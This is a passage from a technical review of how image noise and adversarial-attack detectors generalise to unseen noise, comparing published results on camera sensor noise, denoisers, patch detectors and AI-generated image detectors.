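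The largest of the 36 gaps was on Flow attacks on photographs from the STL-10 dataset, where AUROC was 99.76% for the specialist and 90.13% for the PGD-trained detector. By the same calculation, the specialist would catch 99% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate and the PGD-trained detector 57%, a gap of 42 points compared with about 10 in AUROC.

A detector with a very high AUROC can still miss attacks when false alarms must be rare. One of the specialists in *NeuroTrace* had an AUROC of 99.68% but caught only 89% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

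### The average and the worst case

An average over attacks can conceal one that usually succeeds. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, therefore define two separate goals for a model D facing a set of attacks A:

Gen(D) = min over a in A of P(D, a), and Acc(D) = average over a in A of P(D, a),

where P(D, a) is the model's performance under attack a. They call the minimum generalisability and the average accuracy. Their models look for hate speech, rumours and extremist content in text that someone may have reworded to avoid detection. Such a model must still recognise the content, so it corresponds to a noise-trained classifier, but the definitions work equally well for a detector of noise.

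*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports an average accuracy of 96.3% across the 13 attacks and corruptions in its main results, with a minimum of 85.7% on Gaussian blur. Its test on unseen attacks covers four attacks and leaves out blur, so the minimum accuracy in that test may well be too high an estimate of the worst case.

Chai and colleagues define A as all possible attacks, including those not yet invented. They acknowledge that this makes the minimum impossible to compute. Researchers can only find the lowest score among the attacks they try, and trying more attacks can lower that score but not raise it.

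Small test sets introduce an error in the other direction. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 95% on each of ten attacks, and researchers test it on 100 images per attack. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 92%, just by chance.

The minimum also does not separate poor transfer from difficult noise, because it leaves out the specialist's score. One of the PGD-trained detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested scored about the same on CW and Flow, but only Flow had a large gap. A designer should look for the largest gap to find out what the training mixture lacks, but the lowest score is more useful for finding out how the system could fail.

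Noise chosen by someone who knows the detector is a harder test than any of these. A good score on held-out attacks doesn't show that a detector would pass it.

### Results without a matching specialist

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number, with a secret pattern determining whether it rounds up or down. It then compares two sets of neighbours for each image, one based on the classifier's features and the other on the rounded pixels. Six numbers summarise how much the two sets differ, and an SVM trained on clean and attacked images uses them to decide whether the image was attacked.

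For the test on unseen attacks, this SVM was trained on FGSM and PGD attacks. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of two older methods. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average for clean images of each class. Feature squeezing flags an image if slight smoothing changes the classifier's output too much.

| Unseen attack | Prime quantization (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Feature squeezing (%) |
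|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 97.5 | 71 | 90 |
| Square | 93.5 | 88 | 94.5 |
| Spatial (rotates and shifts the image) | 95.5 | 86 | 92.5 |
| Patch (covers part of the image) | 95 | 91 | 89.5 |

The new detector did best on three of the four attacks, while feature squeezing was one point ahead on Square. The new detector caught at least 98% of the attacked images in each test. But if each test had as many clean images as attacked ones, the detector also flagged 5% to 11% of the clean images, so most of its errors were false alarms.

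*Provable Adversarial Detection* gives no specialist scores for this test, and its main results aren't comparable, so the gap can't be computed. In the main results the detector scored 97.0% to 98.0% on CW, Square and patch attacks and 96.8% on spatial ones, which would put the gaps at up to about four points. But feature squeezing, which doesn't learn from attacked images, had an accuracy of 67.8% on patch attacks in the main results and 89.5% here, so something other than the training attacks must have changed between the tests, perhaps the attack settings.

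*NeuroTrace* does report specialists, but they don't correspond to its test on unseen attacks either. That test is well designed because it leaves a whole group of attacks out of training. One detector was trained on three attacks that had full access to the classifier and tested on three that did not, and another did the reverse. The detectors were between 96.67% and 100% accurate.

These figures are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test used 30 clean and 30 attacked images. A detector that catches 30 out of 30 attacked images could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. The specialists were tested on 200 clean and 200 attacked images. On FGSM, the specialist scored 96.75% and the detector trained on the other group scored 100%, but this negative gap may come from chance or from differences in the amount of training data.

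*NeuroTrace* also used unusually strong noise, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, roughly ten times the common limit of 8/255. If a detector trained on other attacks still catches nearly all noise this strong, the gap will be close to zero however narrow the training mixture is.

### Detectors that learn from no attack noise

A designer can avoid choosing training noise by using a detector that learns only from clean images, so every noise at test time is unseen. The Mahalanobis detector works this way, and so does MagNet, which trains a network to reproduce clean images and flags inputs it reproduces badly. Feature squeezing needs clean images only to set its threshold.

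The next table gives CIFAR-10 detection rates from the main results of *Provable Adversarial Detection*. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies and detection rates.

| Images | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Prime quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, caught | 95% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| FGSM, caught | 60% | 43% | 15% | 97% |
| Square, caught | 91% | 98% | 15% | 97% |
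| Gaussian blur, caught | 12% | 25% | 23% | 73% |
| Clean, flagged | 13% | 21% | 26% | 1% to 2% |

Training a detector without attacks doesn't make it equally sensitive to all of them. MagNet caught most PGD attacks but flagged a smaller share of FGSM images than of clean ones. On blur, the three older methods did little or no better than chance. Each method measures one kind of departure from normal images, so it misses noise that doesn't change that measurement. However, the researchers were comparing these methods with their own, and these methods might have done better with other settings.

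Detection can get worse when clean images vary more. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every image, clean or attacked. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55, so changing the threshold would hardly have helped.

The classifier's own confidence is an even simpler measure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on the same attacks as their detector, which was trained only on PGD. Confidence had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 36 comparisons, but its AUROC ranged from 58% to almost 100%, while the detector's never fell below 90%.

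Another approach adds noise to the image at test time and measures how the classifier's features respond. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied this with CLIP, the image-text network. They measure the drift

τ(x) = ‖ F(x) − F(x + noise) ‖,

where F gives CLIP's features for an image. The added noise is a probe, so the detector doesn't need to learn what an attack looks like.

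With weak added noise, the features of attacked images drift slightly less than those of clean images, but with strong noise they drift much more. Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack moves the features into a small, fragile region, and that weak noise leaves them there while strong noise pushes them out. At some noise strength in between, the average drift is the same for clean and attacked images. Below that strength, a rule that flags high drift would tend to flag clean images more than attacked ones.

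An earlier method, TTC, flags images whose features drift unusually little under weak noise, then alters them to counteract the attack. When Malik and colleagues replaced this rule with one that flags high drift under strong noise, accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images fell from 69.7% to 69.6%. The new rule wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean images.

These are classification accuracies, but they give a rough idea of how many attacks the rule missed. CLIP alone got almost no attacked images right. Applying TTC's correction to every image gave 70.9% accuracy on attacked images, 1.3 points more than applying it only to flagged images. The rule therefore missed about 2% of the attacked images that CLIP would have classified correctly after the correction.

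That test used the PGD attack, and Malik and colleagues had already used PGD and the same eight datasets to choose the threshold and the strength of the added noise. By the standard Dai and colleagues propose, PGD was a known attack even though nothing was trained on it.

Results on three other attacks, including CW and MI-FGSM, are better evidence. Accuracy under these attacks was only 1.2 to 2.4 points lower than under PGD. All three had the same limit of 4/255 per pixel, so we can learn little from the test about weaker noise or other kinds of change. The test also lacks a specialist for comparison.

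The method also depends on the classifier. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the rule doesn't apply to such models. Making the classifier more robust may therefore remove the signal this detector uses.

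## From synthetic noise to natural and sensor noise

Nearly all the test noise in the experiments so far came from a formula or an algorithm, including the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which only imitate natural ones. The grain in a photograph comes from a sensor, and the camera's software then changes it. Some detectors look for something other than noise, such as a printed patch or signs that an AI generated the image. Unseen noise can cause false alarms as well as misses in these detectors.

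### How a camera makes noise

The number of photons that reach a pixel during an exposure varies at random, with a variance equal to its average. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. The sensor's electronics add noise that doesn't depend on the light. A common model combines the two:

x′ = x + √(a·x + b)·z,

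where z comes from a standard normal distribution, a sets the strength of the photon noise (shot noise) and b that of the electronic noise. Gaussian noise is the special case a = 0. When a is above 0, no single σ fits the whole picture, because bright areas have more noise than dark ones.

The camera then applies a tone curve that brightens shadows and amplifies the noise in them. If the curve were an exact square root, shot noise would be equally strong at every brightness, because the slope of the curve would fall as fast as the noise grew. The Anscombe transform uses this to make shot noise resemble Gaussian noise. *Learning to Translate Noise for Robust Image Denoising* (Ha, Ryou et al., 2024) points out that a fixed transformation like this can't adapt to the variety of real noise.

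Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so one noisy reading affects several pixels. Ha and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring pixels in the noise of real photographs. These correlations affect any detector that compares pixels with their neighbours. Suppose a residual is a pixel minus the average of the four pixels around it. Independent noise of strength σ adds 1.25σ² to the variance of the residuals. If a camera averages the noise over 2 × 2 blocks around each pixel and the result still has strength σ, it adds only 0.375σ², or 30% as much. The one-feature detector, trained on independent noise that adds 1 to the residual variance, has a threshold of 1.33. Smoothed noise of the same strength gives an average score of 1.30, so the detector misses more than half of these images.

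Compression and resizing alter the grain further. JPEG discards some of the fine detail in each 8 × 8 block, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) notes that both operations can drastically change how well detectors of AI-generated images perform.

Noise also differs between cameras, so *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) treats denoising as one of the main parts of a camera's software that designers must adapt to each camera model. *GuidNoise* (2025) notes that noise also varies with the scene and the ISO setting, which controls amplification.

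Every photograph has some sensor noise, so the label 0 in a detector's training set means "no added noise". A detector whose clean training images all show well-lit scenes may flag an ordinary night photograph, so the clean class needs to include grainy photographs if the detector is meant to accept natural grain.

### Tests on recorded noise

A short literature search found no study that trains a detector on synthetic noise and tests it on recorded sensor noise. The closest result is for audio. In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a score for how strongly noise disturbs the inner layers of an audio language model, which answers questions about recordings. They fitted the score using white Gaussian noise and recordings of crowds, traffic and machines, then tested it on these four noises and three others. Clean audio scored 1.21.

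| Noise | Score with weak noise (10 dB) | Score with strong noise (−10 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four fitted noises | 1.80 | 3.08 |
| Animals (unseen) | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| Shower (unseen) | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Wind (unseen) | 1.40 | 1.92 |

Scores were much lower on unseen noise than on fitted noise, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as only slightly lower. Unseen noise at −10 dB scored about the same as fitted noise at 10 dB, despite being 100 times as powerful relative to the signal. A threshold set for weak fitted noise would therefore miss much of the unseen noise unless that noise was very loud. The miss rate can't be calculated from the published averages because they don't show how much scores vary between recordings. Three of the four fitted noises were also recordings, so the experiment doesn't test purely synthetic training.

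Tests of image denoisers provide better evidence about camera noise. Ha and colleagues tested denoisers on SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs, and eight other sets of real noisy photographs. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). A drop of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times as large. Restormer and NAFNet are two denoising networks.

| Training noise | Restormer, SIDD | Restormer, other eight | NAFNet, SIDD | NAFNet, other eight |
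|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 23.99 | 36.86 | – | – |
| SIDD only | 40.02 | 38.78 | 39.97 | 38.43 |
| SIDD and Gaussian | 39.67 | 38.65 | 39.61 | 38.70 |
| SIDD and Gaussian, plus noise translation | 39.22 | 39.91 | 39.24 | 39.94 |

The Gaussian-only Restormer was designed for noise of unknown strength, but its squared error on SIDD was about 40 times that of the version trained on SIDD, a gap of 16 dB. The gap was only 1.9 dB on the other eight collections, where neither version had trained on the test noise. Much of the benefit of training on real noise was therefore specific to SIDD.

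Adding Gaussian noise to the SIDD training data lowered Restormer's results on the other collections by 0.13 dB and raised NAFNet's by 0.27 dB, while both networks lost about 0.35 dB on SIDD. Ha and colleagues conclude that simply combining the two kinds of noise doesn't significantly improve generalization. However, the mixture was narrow, with all its Gaussian noise at σ = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. The networks trained only on SIDD were also the officially published versions, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison.

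Changing the noise at test time did help. In the last row of the table, a small network first converts whatever noise a photograph contains into something close to Gaussian noise, and the denoiser then removes it. Ha and colleagues got the idea from a simpler trick. One of their denoisers averaged only 17.89 dB on the eight unseen collections, but 39.22 dB when they first added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 to the photographs. They show that the added noise makes the total noise less correlated. The total is also stronger, which probably mattered too, since this denoiser had trained only on images with added noise of at least σ = 15. The denoiser did worst on the Sony photographs, where other denoisers get their best scores, presumably because those images have little noise of their own.

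A detector that looks for noise can't simply copy this trick, because the added noise would make clean images look noisy too.

### More realistic training noise

Denoising researchers have also tried to make synthetic noise more like real camera noise. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* trained a denoiser for many cameras on 20% clean images, 40% real noisy images from one phone camera, and 40% synthetic noisy images based on measurements of other cameras. Each synthetic image kept the ISO setting of the real image it came from, so the noise remained plausible for the exposure.

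*Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) used a generative model of camera noise to make one, two or four noisy versions of each of 15,000 clean image patches, then trained a denoiser on them. With more versions per patch, the denoiser performed about the same on photographs like the training data but better on an outside collection. Variety thus seems to help with unseen cameras when the generated noise is realistic. *GuidNoise* also learned from smartphone photographs alone, yet its generated noise closely resembled that of larger cameras.

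*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) compared two ways of simulating low light for a model that finds people in images. One darkened each photograph evenly, and the other also adjusted the noise according to the physics of the sensor. The second method's results were consistently closer to those on real dark images, but both methods' results still differed clearly from them on AP80, a strict measure of how precisely the model locates each person.

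None of these works trained a noise detector. A detector may also need more realistic training noise than a denoiser does, because it can use any small difference between synthetic and real noise as a shortcut.

### Noise as a nuisance

Unseen noise can change only the miss rate of a noise detector. A detector of patches or AI-generated images also receives noisy images that it should pass, so noise can shift the scores of both these images and the ones it should flag.

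Suppose that scores have a mean of 0 for images without a patch and 3 for images with one, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of 2.05 gives 2% false positives and 17% misses.

| Effect of noise | False positives | Misses | Accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2% | 17% | 90% |
| Raises every score by 1 | 15% | 3% | 91% |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 0.1% | 52% | 74% |

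In the second row, accuracy improves slightly while false alarms become seven times as common. AUROC doesn't change in any row, because the noise shifts both groups equally.

Other corruptions may remove the features a detector relies on. *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its detector of AI-generated images was less accurate under Gaussian blur, and attributes this to the loss of fine detail.

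### Unseen patches and unseen noise

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested detectors of adversarial patches, which are printable images designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They applied ten patches to photographs from ImageNet and COCO. They trained each detector on clean images and images with one of the patches, then tested it on either the same patch or the other nine. Some tests added Gaussian, shot or impulse noise to the images, both with and without patches. This noise came from formulas, so these are still tests on synthetic noise, although Kumar and Agarwal call the noise natural.

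The detectors used features from either the convolutional network VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT). The table shows percentage accuracy with a linear classifier trained on those features by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Some averages come from rounded results for individual patches.

| Test | VGG16, COCO | VGG16, ImageNet | ViT, COCO | ViT, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen patch | 97.8 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
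| Seen patch, unseen noise | 95.9 | 94.9 | – | – |
| Unseen patch | 71.2 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Unseen patch, unseen noise | – | – | 73.7 | 71.3 |

With the ViT, changing the patch lowered performance by 17 to 20 points, and adding noise lowered it by another 5 to 6, about a third as much. Noise seems to do more damage when the patch is also new, but the two noise tests used different feature networks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The drop under noise also isn't a generalisation gap, because no specialist was trained on noisy images.

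Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were missed patches or false alarms on noisy photographs. These two kinds of error need different fixes, as the example with shifted scores shows.

Kumar and Agarwal also tried adding random noise during training, using the ViT and the patch that had given the best transfer. They report that accuracy fell from 85.26% to 79.81% and conclude that noise in training doesn't improve robustness. But their detector trained without noise had nearly the same scores on unseen patches, which to the nearest point were 85% without test noise and 80% with it. The fall may therefore come from the test noise, in which case training with noise made little difference either way. They also don't specify which class received the training noise.

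Robustness to noise matters here because noise makes patches more dangerous. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 83% of clean images, 61% of images with a patch, and 12% of those with both a patch and impulse noise. Noise alone would account for some of that last drop, but it also raised the rate at which patches achieved their intended effect from 7% to 30%.

### Which class receives the noise

The choice of class matters because noise can become a clue to the label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, and the designer adds noise to a share q_r of the real images and q_g of the generated ones, without changing any labels. Then

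P(generated | noisy) = q_g / (q_g + q_r).

If equal shares of real and generated images receive noise, the probability that a noisy image is generated is one half, so the presence of noise doesn't help the detector identify the class. If only generated images receive noise, that probability is 1, and the detector can learn to treat noise as proof that an image is generated.

*FIND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes noise a clue that an image is AI-generated. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale (σ of about 0.2) to copies of real photographs and labels the copies "synthetic". The training set is therefore the same as an ordinary noise detector's, except that the noisy class also includes AI-generated images.

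The researchers trained a detector on images from each of eight generators in turn and tested it on all eight. The table gives accuracy averaged over every combination. In every version, all the noisy images had the label "synthetic".

| Noisy images added to training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.58 |
| AI-generated images with noise | 74.97 |
| Images of pure noise | 75.97 |
| Real and AI-generated images with noise | 84.50 |
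| Real images with noise, and images of pure noise | 85.72 |
| Real images with noise | 88.35 |

Adding noise to real images raised accuracy by almost eight points, while adding it to generated images lowered accuracy by more than five. Class balance probably doesn't explain the difference, since both versions presumably added about the same number of images to the synthetic class.

Li and colleagues argue that the statistics of diffusion-generated images are easier to describe with a mixture of Gaussians, and that adding noise to a photograph has a similar effect. The detector would then learn from the noisy copies what generated images have in common, without being distracted by differences in subject. Another explanation builds on the "sink" that Ojha and colleagues found, where a detector labels every image without familiar traces as real. Noisy copies of real photographs make that strategy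 fail in training, so the detector has to learn more about what real images look like. Noisy generated images don't make it fail, because the detector already labels their clean versions "synthetic".

Every version that added noise to real photographs labeled them "synthetic", including the one that produced the 84.50% result. That result therefore doesn't show what happens when a designer adds noise to both classes in the usual way, keeping the label "real" on noisy real photographs.

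Li and colleagues also didn't test the detector on noisy images, so its false positive rate on grainy photographs is unknown. The rate may be high for photographs taken in very poor light, since their grain could resemble the training noise. Faint grain might cause fewer problems, because a detector trained on strong noise often classifies weak noise as clean. It is uncertain whether training with noise helps other networks as well. The detector in the table used a ViT. With ResNet-50 it reached 80.13%, about one point more than the best earlier method, but the researchers don't report a ResNet-50 result without noise.

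Similarly, if the real training images are JPEG files and the generated ones aren't, a detector can separate them by compression alone. The dataset behind *RAID* avoids this by giving each generated image the same format and compression strength as its real counterpart. Eddoubi and colleagues found that several published detectors did poorly on these images. Retraining on the dataset raised one detector's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.99, and raised that of the CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues from 0.68 to 0.95. The researchers suspect that the processing and the unfamiliar test images both contributed to the low scores, and retraining addressed both at once.

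*RAID* also contains attacked versions of real photographs as well as generated images, so its users can measure false alarms under attack noise.

### Transfer in related systems

Two further studies examine systems other than detectors. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* trained three systems to recognise emotions from video and sound while masking (blanking out) parts of the input. The table gives percentage accuracy on CREMA-D, a set of acted clips showing six emotions.

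| Test input | TMDC | T2DR | GIML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 67.0 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Half masked, strength seen in training | 61.7 | 62.7 | 67.8 |
| Half masked, strength unseen | 61.4 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Gaussian noise, type unseen | 37.9 | 35.8 | 54.1 |

Masking at a strength not used in training reduced accuracy by less than two points, but that strength lay between ones the systems had trained on. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by 20 to 32 points compared with undamaged input. The noise was not matched to the masking in strength, and no specialist trained on it, so part of the drop may reflect harder inputs.

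*General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* introduces GIML, a system with a detector-like component that estimates how damaged the sound and the video are. The component was trained only on masking, but on Gaussian noise the rank correlation between its estimates and the change in the system's features was still 0.97 for sound and 0.96 for video. The published correlations are consistent with a ranking of only eleven points, probably the average results at eleven noise strengths. If so, the component can rank noise levels on average, but it may not separate individual clean clips from noisy ones.

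In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a corruption changed the values in one layer of a classifier of small clothing images. They calculated the covariance of those changes, then retrained the later layers while adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer. When the noise was matched to motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred images rose from 30% to 64%. Noise of the same overall strength but without that covariance structure left accuracy at 29%. Perturbation Forgery also fits a covariance, but to pixel noise.

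The benefit rarely extended to other corruptions. Training with noise derived from rotation, motion blur or blocked-out areas gave little or no protection against other corruptions. The clearest exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, where training for either helped with the other. Training with noise derived from snow also helped with changes in brightness.

Transfer was much better between attacks. Noise derived from any of three gradient-based attacks worked about equally well against all three. Noise derived from Gaussian corruption was nearly as good, and against strong AutoPGD attacks it was better, giving 33% accuracy compared with 25% for noise derived from AutoPGD itself. Preble and colleagues conclude that their method protects against limited groups of related changes, and they suggest deriving the noise from a mixture of corruptions next.
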